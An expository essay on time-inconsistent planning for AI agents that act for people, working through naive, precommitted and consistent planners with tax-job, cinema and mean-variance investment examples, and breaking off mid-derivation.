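# Consistent planning for AI agents that act for people in changing environments

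## What makes a plan time-inconsistent, and how can an agent respond?

Consistent planning means adopting only those plans that an agent will still want to carry out when the time comes. The economist Robert Strotz introduced the idea in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955) to explain how people save, overspend and put things off. Control theorists took it up later, followed by researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. In that field, the idea is relevant to programs that act for a person over weeks or years, such as an assistant that handles somebody's paperwork or a system that manages savings.

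An AI agent acting for a person can settle its whole plan at the start and carry it out regardless, or it can re-evaluate part-way through by asking which continuation is best by the standard that applies then. Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, argue that a learning agent of this kind should choose a plan that re-evaluation won't overturn. Re-evaluation can overturn a plan when something surprising happens, but it can also do so when everything happens as expected, because the agent may now prefer a different continuation to the one it ranked first at the start. Economists call this change in ranking without any surprise time inconsistency.

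### Policies and the principle of optimality

A planning problem consists of dates, states and actions. The state is everything that matters for the decision, such as that a tax return is still undone and the tax office's website is working. At each date the agent observes the state and picks an action, which together with chance determines the next state. A policy assigns an action to every state at every date. "File on Monday, but if the website is down, file on Tuesday" is a policy, or contingent plan, and the agent can respond to news without revising it. "File on Monday" is a fixed-date plan, which stays the same whatever the agent learns along the way. The value function of a policy gives, for each date and state, the total reward the agent can expect from following the policy from then on, with costs counted as negative rewards.

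In the standard version of the problem, the reward at each date depends only on that date's state and action, and the agent adds the rewards up. Bellman's principle of optimality then holds, which means that the rest of a best plan is itself a best plan. To see why, note that the value of a plan at date 1 is the reward it earns at date 1 plus the expected value of what it earns from date 2 on. Suppose that in some state the plan can reach at date 2, another continuation had a higher value. The agent could then have raised the value of the whole plan by including that continuation and leaving the rest unchanged, so the original plan was not the best one. An agent that re-evaluates a best plan will therefore never find a better one, though it may find another that is equally good.

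This proof assumes that a continuation which is better by the standard of date 2 also adds more value to the whole plan by the standard of date 1. If the agent values the same continuation differently at the two dates, switching to the one it prefers at date 2 can make the whole plan worse by the standard of date 1, and the principle fails.

### News and changed standards

An agent may depart from its plan because it learns something new, such as that the tax office has extended a deadline. If its policy covered that possibility, the agent follows the policy. If not, it has to plan again, but it would have planned that way from the beginning had it known. An agent may also depart from its plan because its standard of evaluation has changed. In that case, it has learned nothing unexpected, but it weighs the same facts differently because the date is later.

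A plan is time-inconsistent when the agent later wants to depart from it because its standard for judging plans has changed, rather than because it has learned something new. Strotz leaves risk out of his model to exclude new information as a reason, and asks whether a person will keep to a plan when all his expectations about his wants and his means have come true. For problems that involve chance, Hu and Zhou (2024), in *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, give a definition that separates the two reasons. An agent's preferences are time-inconsistent if the best plan made at one moment and the best plan made at a later moment assign different actions to the same future situation, one that the agent can reach from both. Both plans are policies that specify what to do in that situation, so they already allow for whatever the agent has learned by the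 time it gets there. Only a change in the standard can explain why they disagree.

### Discounting

The best-known changed standard comes from impatience. To discount is to give costs and benefits less weight the later they come. Strotz gives the example of drinking champagne next September 26. If the day matters to him because it is his birthday, its weight stays the same as it approaches, but if the weight depends on how far off the day is, it changes as the day draws near. Only discounting by distance can upset a plan, and it does not always do so. Under exponential discounting, every further period of delay multiplies the weight by the same factor, so the relative weight of 1957 and 1958 is the same whether one decides in 1956 or in 1957. Strotz proved that the exponential function is the only one with this property among discount functions that depend on distance alone.

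*Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner* (Tyson, 2007) states the condition more generally. Plans made at different dates agree if and only if the weight of an outcome is a number that depends only on the outcome's date, divided by a number that depends only on the date of judging. Changing the date of judging then multiplies all the weights by the same factor, so every comparison stays the same.

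People do not seem to discount in this way. In 1999 the economists O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later*, offered an example. Asked on February 1 to choose between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15, virtually everyone would take the seven hours. On April 1 itself, most of us would put the work off. Their model of this is quasi-hyperbolic discounting, a formula that goes back to Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak in 1968. Writing u(t) for the satisfaction (or, if negative, the cost) at date t, the person at date t maximises

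U(t) = u(t) + b × [d × u(t+1) + d² × u(t+2) + …]

where d is an ordinary exponential factor and b, a number below 1, applies equally to everything that is not happening now. O'Donoghue and Rabin set d to 1, which leaves a very simple rule: present costs count in full, and b multiplies all future costs. With b = 0.5, the two jobs weigh 3.5 and 4 on February 1, but 7 and 4 on April 1. Two future dates count equally against each other right up to the moment when the nearer one arrives, and then it suddenly counts twice as much.

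### A job with three possible dates

Suppose an assistant must make sure its user's tax papers are in order, and can schedule the work at date 1, 2 or 3. The work takes 4 hours of the user's time at date 1, 6 at date 2 and 10 at date 3, because receipts get lost. The benefit comes later and is the same whichever date the assistant chooses, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The assistant weighs the hours as the user does, with b = 0.5. It can start the job or wait at dates 1 and 2, but must do the job at date 3 if it has waited until then. The example follows a similar three-date problem in Sarver's (2024) lecture notes, *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*.

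With b = 1 there would be nothing to discuss, since 4 is less than 6 and 6 is less than 10, and the assistant would act at date 1. With b = 0.5 the weights are these:

| Job done at | Hours | Weight before date 1 | Weight at date 1 | Weight at date 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | (already past) |
| Date 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Date 3 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The precommitted plan is the policy that is best as judged at date 1, and the assistant follows it even if it would judge another policy better later. At date 1 the weights are 4, 3 and 5, so the plan is to do the job at date 2. The assistant needs something to hold it to the plan, such as an appointment that neither it nor the user can cancel.

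A naive re-planner computes the best plan at each date and wrongly assumes that it will stick to it. At date 1 it makes the same calculation as before and waits, intending to act at date 2. At date 2 it compares 6 hours now with 10 hours at date 3, which it counts as only 5, and waits again. At date 3 it has no choice left, and the user spends 10 hours. Nothing unexpected has happened between date 1 and date 3. As Sarver shows, such an agent keeps waiting as long as the hours required at the next date are less than 1/b times the hours required now, here less than double. Over a long enough horizon, a job that would take almost no time at the start can therefore grow to any number of hours by the end.

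The consistent planner works backwards. It must act at date 3 if it has not acted before then. At date 2, acting would weigh 6 and waiting would weigh 5, so it would wait. Waiting at date 1 therefore means acting at date 3, which has a weight of 5. Acting at date 1 weighs only 4, so the planner acts then. Its full policy is "act at date 1, wait at date 2, act at date 3". The planner never carries out the instruction for date 2, because the job is already done, but acting at date 1 is right because the planner would wait at date 2. In general, a consistent plan is a policy that the agent has no reason to deviate from at any date, given what it will do afterwards.

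The naive and the consistent planner are nearly the same in program code. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote both as a short recursion in which the planner simulates its own next choices. When the naive planner simulates a choice three steps ahead, it discounts rewards by their delay from today. The consistent planner resets the delay to zero at each simulated choice, because zero is the delay it will face when it actually makes that choice. In their example, two walkers head for a vegetarian café. The naive one takes the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and ends up in the shop, while the consistent one takes a detour to avoid it.

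In the three-date job, foresight helps only when b is between 0.4 and 0.6, where the three agents act differently, as described. If b is at least 0.6, the agent is no longer tempted to wait at date 2, so all three do the job on the same date. If b is below 0.4, the consistent planner foresees that waiting leads to date 3 but waits anyway, because 10 hours at date 3 weigh less than 4 hours today. The agent with a precommitted plan still does the job at date 2.

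The foresight also has to be accurate. Suppose the assistant has b = 0.5 but believes that its b will be 0.6 from tomorrow. It predicts that it will act at date 2, so it waits at date 1. At date 2 it waits again, and it finishes where the naive re-planner does. Sarver shows more generally that, for any given job, a small enough error of this kind does no harm, but that any error, however small, does great harm in some job.

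The ranking of the three outcomes depends on the date. At date 1 the order is precommitted, consistent, naive. At date 2 the precommitted outcome comes last, since 6 is more than 5, and the consistent planner's outcome comes first whether or not one counts the 4 hours already spent. Before date 1, when every cost is still in the future, the order is consistent, precommitted, naive. O'Donoghue and Rabin prefer to judge from this earlier, "long-run" point of view, but concede that welfare comparisons are problematic in principle when a person's preferences differ from one date to another. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, make the same complaint about the whole approach, because it treats the person at each decision point as a separate agent when judging welfare.

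The consistent plan is best as judged before date 1 only because of the particular numbers used. In Sarver's own three-date problem, the costs are 3, 8 and 13 and the benefits are 12, 18 and 18, so the net gains are 9, 10 and 5. The consistent planner again acts at date 1 to prevent its own later delay, but from the long-run point of view this is too early, because the net gain is highest at date 2.

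The consistent planner fares worse when the pleasant part comes first. Sarver takes four weekends on which one could go to the cinema once, with films worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. The naive agent holds out until the third weekend. The consistent planner knows that it would give in on the third, so it would give in on the second, and so it goes on the first, to the worst film. Judged from the first weekend, that film is worth 3, while the naive agent's is worth half of 8, or 4. Whether the job is pleasant or unpleasant, the consistent planner never acts later than the naive agent. This is because the naive agent acts only if acting now beats every later date, whereas the consistent planner acts if it beats the one date on which it would otherwise act.

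### From Strotz to the game between dates

Strotz's paper describes all three responses, using the case of a person with a fixed stock to consume over a fixed period. A person who does not notice the conflict keeps revising his plan, and Strotz calls him a spendthrift. A person who notices it can precommit by removing the later choice or attaching a penalty to it. The paper opens with the lines of the *Odyssey* in which the hero asks to be tied tighter if he begs for release. It later gives the examples of Christmas savings clubs and Strotz's own habit of taking his salary over twelve months instead of nine, which meant giving up interest he could have used. A person who cannot precommit can still use consistent planning, the search for "the best plan among those that he will actually follow".

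This definition has outlasted Strotz's method of finding such a plan. He concluded that a consistent planner should replace its true discount function with an exponential one that falls at the same rate at the present moment. Tyson recounts that Pollak found this analysis defective in 1968. Pollak apparently also introduced the usual names for an agent that overlooks its inconsistency ("naive") and one that foresees it ("sophisticated"). Strotz divides time into short intervals and lets the person decide how to spread consumption within each one, while holding fixed the amount left for afterwards. This is a flaw because a person who distrusts his later conduct has to decide how much to leave, since what he does later will depend on what he has left. Later research had the person choose one period's consumption at a time, an alternative that Strotz mentions in a footnote but sets aside as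 apparently more complex and less fruitful.

In 1973, Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari treated each decision period as a separate player and solved for the Nash equilibria of the resulting game, which are combinations of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own strategy. The version used today, subgame perfect equilibrium, is stricter because it requires that no player gain by deviating in any situation, including those the players never reach.

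In the three-date job, the precommitted plan does not meet this definition because the player at date 2 gains by waiting (5 against 6). The naive agent's behaviour also fails, because the player at date 1 would gain by acting (4 against 5) if it knew what was coming. "Act, wait, act" meets the definition at every date. Some control theorists defend re-planning at every date, which they call dynamic optimality, but Lesmana and Pun set it aside because it ignores the links between one date's problem and the next.

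In this game, Strotz's solution may not be well defined when there are infinitely many options, as Gul and Pesendorfer show by building on an example of Peleg and Yaari's. A small change in what the earlier player does can make the later player's choice jump, so the earlier player may have no best option.

A consistent plan can look arbitrary even in a small finite problem. If the cost of a job rises by half at each date and b is 0.5, the consistent planner acts at date 1 when the number of dates is odd and at date 2 when it is even. Sarver calls this pattern strange and potentially unrealistic. He blames it partly on the equilibrium concept and partly on how stark the problem is, with a fixed final date and no uncertainty. He notes that a later model with uncertainty and no final date yields a simple threshold rule.

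### Other sources of time inconsistency

An agent's standard can also change for reasons other than discounting. Lesmana and Pun compare the usual problem, in which the agent adds up rewards, with a more general one, and find two differences that can break the principle of optimality. First, rewards may depend on the date from which the agent is judging, as in non-exponential discounting, and on its state at that date. Second, the criterion may contain a term that is non-linear in an expectation.

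Preferences that depend on the state can make a plan time-inconsistent. Suppose a user measures gains and losses from her current balance and minds a loss twice as much as she enjoys an equal gain. Her balance is 100, and she considers in advance whether her assistant should stop if it rises to 110 or take a bet that adds 10 with probability 0.6 and loses 10 with probability 0.4. Measured from 100, stopping is worth 10 and the bet is worth 0.6 × 20 = 12, since losing the bet only returns her to 100. She therefore prefers the bet. Once her balance reaches 110, she measures from there, so stopping is worth 0 and the bet is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. She now prefers to stop, even though she had foreseen the rise.

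Variance, which investors use to measure risk, is the usual example of a non-linear term. Suppose an agent values an uncertain payoff at its mean minus a quarter of its variance. A coin toss comes first. On heads, the user receives 10 and the agent has nothing to decide. On tails, the agent chooses between a sure 4 and a bet that pays 3 or 9 with equal probability.

After tails, the sure payment is worth 4 and the bet is worth 6 − 9/4 = 3.75, so the agent takes the sure payment. Before the toss, it would have chosen the bet. A plan to take the sure 4 after tails has mean 7 and variance 9, so it is worth 4.75, while a plan to take the bet has mean 8 and variance 8.5, so it is worth 5.875. The agent uses the same formula at both times, without discounting. But before the toss, part of the variance comes from the gap between the average payments after heads and tails, which the bet narrows from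 6 to 4. After the toss, that gap no longer counts, and the agent considers only the bet's own risk.

Distorted probabilities can also make a plan time-inconsistent. In cumulative prospect theory, a psychological model of choice under risk, people give too much weight to small probabilities of extreme outcomes. Hu and Zhou describe a casino gambler with such preferences who plans to stop if she loses and continue if she wins, but does the reverse once she is playing.

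An AI agent can have criteria like these even when its designers are not trying to copy human psychology. Designers often alter a reward to correct unintended behaviour or to make the agent explore or adapt more. Lesmana and Pun warn that any such change to a time-consistent criterion may make it time-inconsistent.

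## Why should an agent acting for a person use a consistent plan?

Lesmana and Pun give two reasons for preferring a consistent plan to a precommitted one. One is practical. Where the principle of optimality fails, there is no general and efficient method for finding precommitted plans, which would be a reason to settle for a consistent plan even if the precommitted one were better. Their other reason is that a consistent plan suits an agent that learns as it goes, acts for a person and works in a world that changes. They make this case in a single paragraph, which comes down to five premises:

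1. In an uncertain environment, events depart from what the agent expected when it made its plan, and the problem is worse when the plan covers a long period.
2. People left to themselves reassess their plans and, for lack of self-control, tend to depart from them.
3. Devices that would hold somebody to a plan may be unavailable or useless.
4. An agent acting for a person should keep its plan open to re-evaluation, so that it can anticipate changes in the environment and update its information.
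5. Consistent plans are robust under re-evaluation, and precommitted plans are not.

They conclude that such an agent should use a consistent plan.

In a footnote to the word "robust", Lesmana and Pun restrict premise 5. They say a consistent plan is robust only to the agent's own sources of time inconsistency, such as the way it discounts, and not to risk or uncertainty from the environment. Because these sources are internal to the agent, Lesmana and Pun assume that an agent aware of its inconsistency knows them from the start and can plan around them. An assistant with b = 0.5 knows today that at date 2 it will count that day's hours in full, but it doesn't know that the tax office is about to change its forms, and it can't learn this by planning consistently.

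Premises 1 and 4 are about changes in the world, while premise 5 is about changes in the agent's standard. This leaves a gap in the argument that the rest of the paper doesn't close. Lesmana and Pun assume that the probabilities of moving from one state to another stay fixed, and in their demonstration the agent trains in a simulated stock market whose average return and volatility never change.

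The conclusion doesn't depend on the world changing. *Who Are I* (He and Zhou, 2021), a survey of research on time inconsistency, calls the consistent plan a rational choice when the agent foresees its inconsistency and a commitment device is unhelpful or unavailable. These two conditions are close to premises 2 and 3 alone.

Premise 2 is plausible, but Lesmana and Pun support it with weak evidence. They cite Kahneman and Tversky's *Intuitive Prediction* (1979) and De Bondt and Thaler's *Does the Stock Market Overreact?* (1985), which deal with errors in forecasting and in reacting to news, not with people who abandon their plans. He and Zhou cite better evidence from field studies and experiments in which commitment devices proved popular. People who seek out such a device presumably expect to stray from their plans without one. But the same studies are evidence against premise 3, since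 these people did find a device.

*Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) shows that a commitment device can still be useless. In one example, an agent that foresees its own impatience may place extra rewards along its path to collect later. It has to pay for them in advance, and its impatience inflates that cost. If present costs count double, putting up a reward of 10 feels like losing 20, and the agent gets back at most 10. It will therefore never put up more than the best path's advantage over the path it would take anyway. In some problems, the agent still does exponentially worse than it would on the best path. A program may not need such devices, since its designers may be able to make it follow a plan.

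### Three meanings of "open to re-evaluation"

Premise 4 requires a plan that is open to re-evaluation, which can mean three different things:

- **Responding to news.** The plan is a policy, with an instruction for each thing the agent might learn.
- **Recomputing.** The agent sets its policy aside and works out a new one from what it now believes and the standard it now has.
- **Surviving recomputation.** When the agent works out a new policy, it arrives at the old one again.

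An agent in a changing world has good reason to respond to news and recompute its plan. Premise 5, however, is about whether a plan still holds after the agent recomputes it. To argue for consistent planning on the grounds that the world changes, one would have to show that consistent planners respond better to news or need to recompute less.

### News that the agent foresaw

In the tax example, the job again takes 4 hours if done at date 1 and 6 if done at date 2, with b = 0.5. At date 3 it now takes either 2 hours or 18, with equal chance, depending on whether the tax office brings in a simpler form. The assistant finds out which at date 2, before deciding whether to wait longer.

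The job still takes 10 hours on average at date 3, so the three fixed-date plans still have weights of 4, 3 and 5 at date 1. The best of them is to do the job at date 2. A policy that depends on the news is better. Under this policy, the assistant waits at date 1, does the job at date 2 if it would take 18 hours at date 3, and leaves it until date 3 if it would take only 2 hours then. The user spends either 6 hours or 2, which is 4 on average, and after discounting this has a weight of 2 at date 1.

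The precommitted, naive and consistent planners all follow this policy. At date 2, the later standard agrees with the earlier one whatever the news is:

| Hours at date 3 | Judged at date 1: act at date 2 | Judged at date 1: wait | Judged at date 2: act now | Judged at date 2: wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 18 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 9 |

The naive planner has no reason to change its mind, and the consistent planner foresees no lapse to prevent by acting at date 1. Being able to respond to foreseen news is a reason to use a policy instead of a fixed date, but it does not favour consistent planning over precommitment.

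The two standards give different answers only if the job would take between 6 and 12 hours at date 3. In that range, the assistant would prefer at date 1 to do the job at date 2, but would prefer to wait once date 2 arrived. If the two possible times were 9 and 11 hours, the average would again be 10, and the three planners would behave just as they did when the time needed was certain. So more uncertainty does not necessarily make time inconsistency worse. Here, widening the spread from 9 and 11 hours to 2 and 18 removes the conflict.

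Control theorists have a general version of this result. *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems* (Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues, 2010) describes a manager who controls a stock of goods and wants to minimise total costs over several periods. If the manager lists all the decisions at the start and the model is exact, the rest of the list is still optimal at every later date. If a disturbance shifts the stock, the list is generally no longer optimal, and a manager who solves the problem again will decide differently. A rule that gives a decision for each level of the stock stays optimal whatever the disturbance was. *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (2022) also stresses that whether a problem counts as time-consistent depends on the form of its solutions.

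Premise 1 is therefore a good objection to lists. But a precommitted plan is a policy, so an agent that sticks to it still responds to any event its model includes.

### Changes that the agent did not foresee

The model may also leave something out. Suppose the assistant is following the policy from the example and learns at date 2 that the simpler form is coming. Under the policy, it should wait. But the tax office has also started to ask for a certified copy of every receipt, so the job will now take 20 hours at date 3. The assistant's model did not include this possibility.

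If the assistant carries out its policy regardless, the user spends 20 hours, whether the assistant used precommitment or consistent planning, because both lead to the same policy in this job. If the assistant recomputes, it compares 6 hours now with 20 hours later, which it counts as 10, and does the job at date 2. A plan computed once from a wrong model is equally outdated whether it is consistent or precommitted, and the agent has to recompute it.

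A consistent plan does have one advantage when the model is wrong. If the error brings the agent into a situation it expected never to reach, the consistent plan still has a sensible instruction, whereas a precommitted plan's instruction there can be arbitrary. This advantage is limited, because a designer can complete the precommitted plan by choosing the best continuation in such situations, judged by the standard of date 1. Neither plan has an instruction for a situation that the model omits.

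Van Staden, Dang and Forsyth (2019), in *The surprising robustness of dynamic Mean-Variance portfolio optimization to model misspecification errors*, study investors who want a high average return and a low variance. The investors derive their strategy from one model of asset prices but trade in a market that may follow a completely different one. They find that precommitted and consistent strategies are both surprisingly robust to this mismatch. This is evidence against the claim that precommitted plans in particular perform worse as the world departs from expectations, though only for the mean-variance criterion and investment decisions.

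However, *On Robust Multi-Period Pre-Commitment and Time-Consistent Mean-Variance Portfolio Optimization* (2017) reports situations in which the consistent strategy offers a better trade-off between return and risk than the precommitted one, a result the paper calls counter-intuitive. *Multi-period Mean-Buffered Probability of Exceedance in Defined Contribution Portfolio Optimization* (2025) explains that a consistent plan solves the precommitted planner's problem with an added constraint. The consistent plan should therefore never do better when the model is right and both plans are judged from the start. The 2017 paper suggests that the constraint sometimes protects the investor. This favours consistent planning, but the benefit is a side effect that appears in some situations, and a designer could not count on it without testing for it.

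A plan based on a wrong model may still meet its target but do worse in ways that are hard to notice. In *Robust exploratory mean-variance problem with drift uncertainty* (2021), an investor misjudges how much return the market pays for risk. Average final wealth is still on target, but the variance is larger than necessary, which someone who checked only the average would miss.

A consistent plan deals with changes in the agent's standard, so researchers who also want it to cope with an unknown model need a separate method. *Time-inconsistent Markovian control problems under model uncertainty* (2020) combines subgame perfect planning with a method that learns the unknown parameters and guards against unfavourable values of them.

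### The argument repaired

A changing world can still give an agent an indirect reason to plan consistently. No model covers everything, so an agent that works for somebody over months will sometimes have to recompute its plan, and it will judge by the standard that applies then. An agent that precommitted to a plan may now drop it even though the world has hardly changed, which makes it a naive re-planner. If the plan was consistent, the agent will arrive at it again unless its model has changed, or its standard has changed in a way it didn't foresee. An agent that is going to recompute should therefore plan consistently from the start.

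Suppose the assistant receives the tax job one date earlier, at date 0. The work would take 3 hours at date 0 and, as in the original example, 4, 6 and 10 hours at dates 1, 2 and 3. At date 0 the assistant weighs these options as 3, 2, 3 and 5, so the precommitted plan is to do the job at date 1. The consistent planner also intends to do it at date 1, because it foresees that it will then prefer doing the job immediately, which will weigh 4, to leaving it until date 3, which will weigh 5.

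At date 1 the assistant learns that the job would take 9 hours at date 3 instead of 10, and it recomputes. This news is no reason to change anything by the standard of date 0. But if the assistant looks for the best plan by the standard of date 1, doing the job at dates 1, 2 and 3 has weights of 4, 3 and 4.5, so it puts the job off until date 2. At date 2 it compares 6 with 4.5 and puts the job off again, and the job takes the user 9 hours instead of 4. A consistent planner that recomputes at date 1 predicts that waiting would mean doing the job at date 3, with a weight of 4.5 rather than 4, so it does the job at date 1.

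Rudloff, Street and Valladão (2014), in *Time Consistency and Risk Averse Dynamic Decision Models*, use this idea to interpret time consistency. They consider a policy time-consistent if and only if the agent will actually carry out the decisions it plans. Otherwise even the first decision is suboptimal, because the agent chose it to fit later decisions that it won't make. In their investment example, naive re-planning does worst of the three approaches. Re-planning can also waste work already done. The agents in *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning* (2014), which discount as the assistant does, may start a project that looks worthwhile and abandon it partway through.

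### What the repaired argument still needs

The repaired argument depends on how the agent recomputes its plan. At date 0, the precommitted and the consistent planner both intended to do the job at date 1, but they asked different questions when date 1 came. An agent that asks which continuation is best by its current standard will overturn many consistent plans too. A consistent plan survives if the agent asks which action is best given what it will actually do afterwards. This requires the agent to predict its own later standards, which Lesmana and Pun assume it knows. Sarver's result about small errors applies here, because an assistant that slightly underestimates its later impatience can end up with the same outcome as a naive one.

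The argument's most doubtful premise is that an agent which updates its model must also update its standard. At date 0, the assistant gave the hours at dates 1, 2 and 3 equal weight. It could store that rule and apply it whenever it recomputes. At date 1 it would then compare 4, 6 and 9 hours and do the job at once, as planned. If it had learned that the job would take only 2 hours at date 3, it would have waited. Such an agent takes account of everything it learns but never becomes a naive re-planner, because it has committed to a standard rather than to a particular action.

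For some standard problems in finance, changing the criterion makes a precommitted plan time-consistent. *Multi-period Mean-Buffered Probability of Exceedance in Defined Contribution Portfolio Optimization* discusses investors who weigh average wealth against the average outcome in the worst few per cent of cases. Their precommitted plan is time-inconsistent under that criterion. But the same plan is also best, and time-consistent, under a criterion that penalises any shortfall below a fixed level of wealth. An investor who works out that level at the start and keeps to it has no incentive to deviate later.

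Carpentier and colleagues reach a similar result by enlarging the state. When they require the final stock to meet a target with some minimum probability, the optimal rule for each stock level no longer stays optimal at later dates. This requirement depends on the probabilities of all the levels the stock might have reached, which can't be determined from the actual level alone. Once the state includes those probabilities, the plan is time-consistent again.

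Rudloff and colleagues mention the objection that if the first date's problem is carried forward in this way, the old objective may make no economic sense at a later date. An investor who has already done well may see no point in guarding against a crash that can no longer happen. The objection is weaker in the tax example, where the stored rule counts every hour of the user's time equally. Its strength depends on whether the agent should serve the user's earlier or later judgement, and the repaired argument depends on the assumption that it should serve the later one.

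A further condition is that the end date stays fixed. Suppose an assistant has 27 hours of paid help to allocate and always spreads what is left evenly over the next three months. It plans to use 9 hours a month. After the first month, 18 hours remain, and the assistant again looks three months ahead and plans to use 6 a month. The plan changed because the fourth month now counts, even though nothing unexpected happened and the assistant isn't impatient. *Time consistency and moving horizons for risk measures* (2009) shows that decisions with a moving horizon are not time-consistent in general. Consistent planning helps little here, because to predict next month's decision the assistant would have to look a month further ahead, to predict the decision after that it would have to look another month further, and so on without end.

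Recomputing with a moving horizon does little harm if the standard is stable and the agent looks far enough ahead. For problems that go on indefinitely with ordinary exponential discounting, *Rolling Horizon Policies in Multistage Stochastic Programming* (2021) derives a formula for how many periods of lookahead at each recomputation are enough to keep the result within any chosen distance of the best possible one. So the repaired argument applies only to agents whose standard changes, and a designer who can give the agent a stable standard doesn't need it.

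Finally, the argument assumes that a plan is better because the agent will keep to it. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) proves that a subgame perfect policy exists under fairly general conditions, but adds that it "isn't always philosophically clear" that an agent should follow one. In Sarver's cinema example, the consistent planner saw the worst film and the naive agent did better. The researchers He and Zhou doubt that one can rank the precommitted, naive and consistent planners, because there is no common criterion for comparing them. To use the repaired argument, a designer has to show that naive re-planning would leave the user worse off on the task in question, by a standard the user accepts.

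## How does an agent compute a consistent plan?

The assistant in the tax example found its consistent plan by working backwards from the last date. This method, backward induction, works for any problem with a last date and finitely many states and actions. The agent has to keep track of more values than in ordinary planning, because it must value the same future by the standards it holds at several different dates. Lesmana and Pun give an algorithm for keeping track of these values, which a learning agent can use too.

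### The criterion and the equilibrium

Suppose the agent acts at dates 1 to T and the problem ends in a final state Z, such as the user's wealth. Lesmana and Pun judge a policy at date s, in state y, by this formula:

V(s, y) = E[R(s, y; s) + R(s, y; s+1) + … + R(s, y; T) + F(s, y, Z)] + G(s, y, E[Z])

E is the expected value when the agent is in state y at date s and follows the policy from then on. R(s, y; t) is the reward at date t, valued by the standard the agent has at date s in state y. F is the value of the final state by the same standard, and G can be any function of the expected final state. If R and F do not depend on s or y, and there is no G, this is the ordinary criterion and Bellman's principle holds.

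In the tax job, R(s, y; t) is minus the hours if t is the same date as s, and minus half the hours if t is later. For the user who measured gains and losses from her current balance, F depends on y. An investor who wants a high mean and a low variance needs G, because the variance of Z, E[Z²] − (E[Z])², includes the square of an expectation. The mean minus half the variance has F = Z − ½Z² and G = ½(E[Z])². The casino gambler doesn't fit the formula, because it uses only undistorted expectations.

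To define the equilibrium, let Q(t, x, a) be the value, judged at date t in state x, of taking action a now and following policy p from the next date on. Then p is a subgame perfect equilibrium if, at every date t, in every state x and for every action a,

Q(t, x, p(t, x)) ≥ Q(t, x, a)

The condition covers only changes at one date at a time, with the later actions fixed. Changing the actions at several dates together may still look better from date 1, and the precommitted plan makes such a change.

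### Why the ordinary recursion fails

Hu and Zhou write backward induction as a series of constrained optimisations. Working from the last date to the first, the agent picks the best action in each state, subject to the constraint that it will follow the actions it has already chosen for later dates. The naive re-planner solves the same problems without this constraint. When there are finitely many actions, each step has a best action, so a problem with a last date has at least one consistent plan.

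In ordinary planning, the agent needs only one number for each state x at the next date, the value V(t+1, x). Bellman's recursion adds the average of these values to today's reward. In a time-inconsistent problem, these values are wrong for evaluating today's choice because they are calculated by tomorrow's standard instead of today's.

In the tax job, acting has a value of −6 at date 2 and waiting has a value of −5. Judged at date 1, the same two continuations are worth −3 and −5. Multiplying the date-2 values by b doesn't give the date-1 values, because it halves the 10 hours at date 3 a second time, when only the 6 hours at date 2 still need halving. The recursion gives wrong values even for a policy that somebody else has fixed, so the error doesn't come from choosing the best action.

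Tomas Björk and Agatha Murgoci published a repair in 2014, which Lesmana and Pun extend from the values of states to the values of actions. Alongside Q, the agent keeps tables of what it expects of the future by the standard of each earlier date and state: the expected reward at each later date, the expected value of F, and the expected final state. Within any one of these tables the standard never changes, so an ordinary recursion works. The agent then corrects Q:

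Q(t, x, a) = reward now + average Q at t+1 − (later outcomes as judged at t+1, on average − the same outcomes as judged at t)

This now gives the correct result in both cases. If the assistant waits at date 1 and acts at date 2, the result is 0 + (−6) − (−6 − (−3)) = −3. If it waits at both dates, the result is 0 + (−5) − (−5 − (−5)) = −5.

The equation replaces tomorrow's judgement with today's. A programmer with an exact model could skip the equation and add up the later outcomes directly by today's standard. The corrected equation is useful for learning because many reinforcement learning methods improve an estimate for one date by comparing it with the estimate for the next, and the equation lets them keep doing this.

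The extra tables can be very large. With 10 dates, 100 states and 10 actions, ordinary planning needs 10,000 action values. The table of expected rewards needs 22 million entries, because it also has to distinguish the date and state in which the agent judges and the date of the reward. If the standard depends on the date but not on the state, the table needs only 220,000 entries. The mean-variance criterion needs only one extra table, for expected final wealth, which is the same size as the ordinary one.

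### A two-period investment

Suppose an agent invests for a user over two periods. In each period it stakes money on an asset that returns +0.3 or −0.1 per unit staked. The two outcomes are equally likely, and the returns in the two periods are independent. Money it doesn't stake earns nothing, and the agent can borrow without interest, so the user's wealth doesn't limit the stake. The agent scores a plan by the expected total gain minus half the variance of the total gain. The return per unit has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.04, since both outcomes are 0.2 away from the mean.

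To find the consistent plan, the agent starts with the second period, when the first result is already known and adds no variance. A stake of u adds 0.1u to the expected gain and 0.04u² to the variance, so it adds 0.1u − 0.02u² to the score. Whatever happened in the first period, the best second stake is u = 0.1/0.04 = 2.5, which adds 0.125. The agent then chooses the first stake, taking the later 2.5 as given. The two results are independent, so their variances add, and a first stake of u gives a total score of 0.1u − 0.02u² + 0.125. The best first stake is also 2.5, which gives the plan a score of 0.25.

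The ordinary recursion would produce a badly wrong plan here. Judged in the second period, the score is the first gain plus 0.125, which averages 0.1u + 0.125. This average grows without limit as u grows, so the agent would borrow and stake as much as it could. Subtracting half the variance of the agent's expected total gain after it learns the first result corrects the error. That expected gain is either 0.3u + 0.25 or −0.1u + 0.25, and half its variance is 0.02u², the term that the ordinary recursion omits.

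**The precommitted plan.** Call the first stake u, the second stake v after a gain and w after a loss. The expected total gain is 0.1u + 0.05v + 0.05w. The variance has two parts. The second period contributes 0.04v² or 0.04w², which is 0.02v² + 0.02w² on average. The rest comes from the gap D between the average final result after a gain and after a loss, where D = 0.4u + 0.1v − 0.1w, and it amounts to D²/4. The score is therefore

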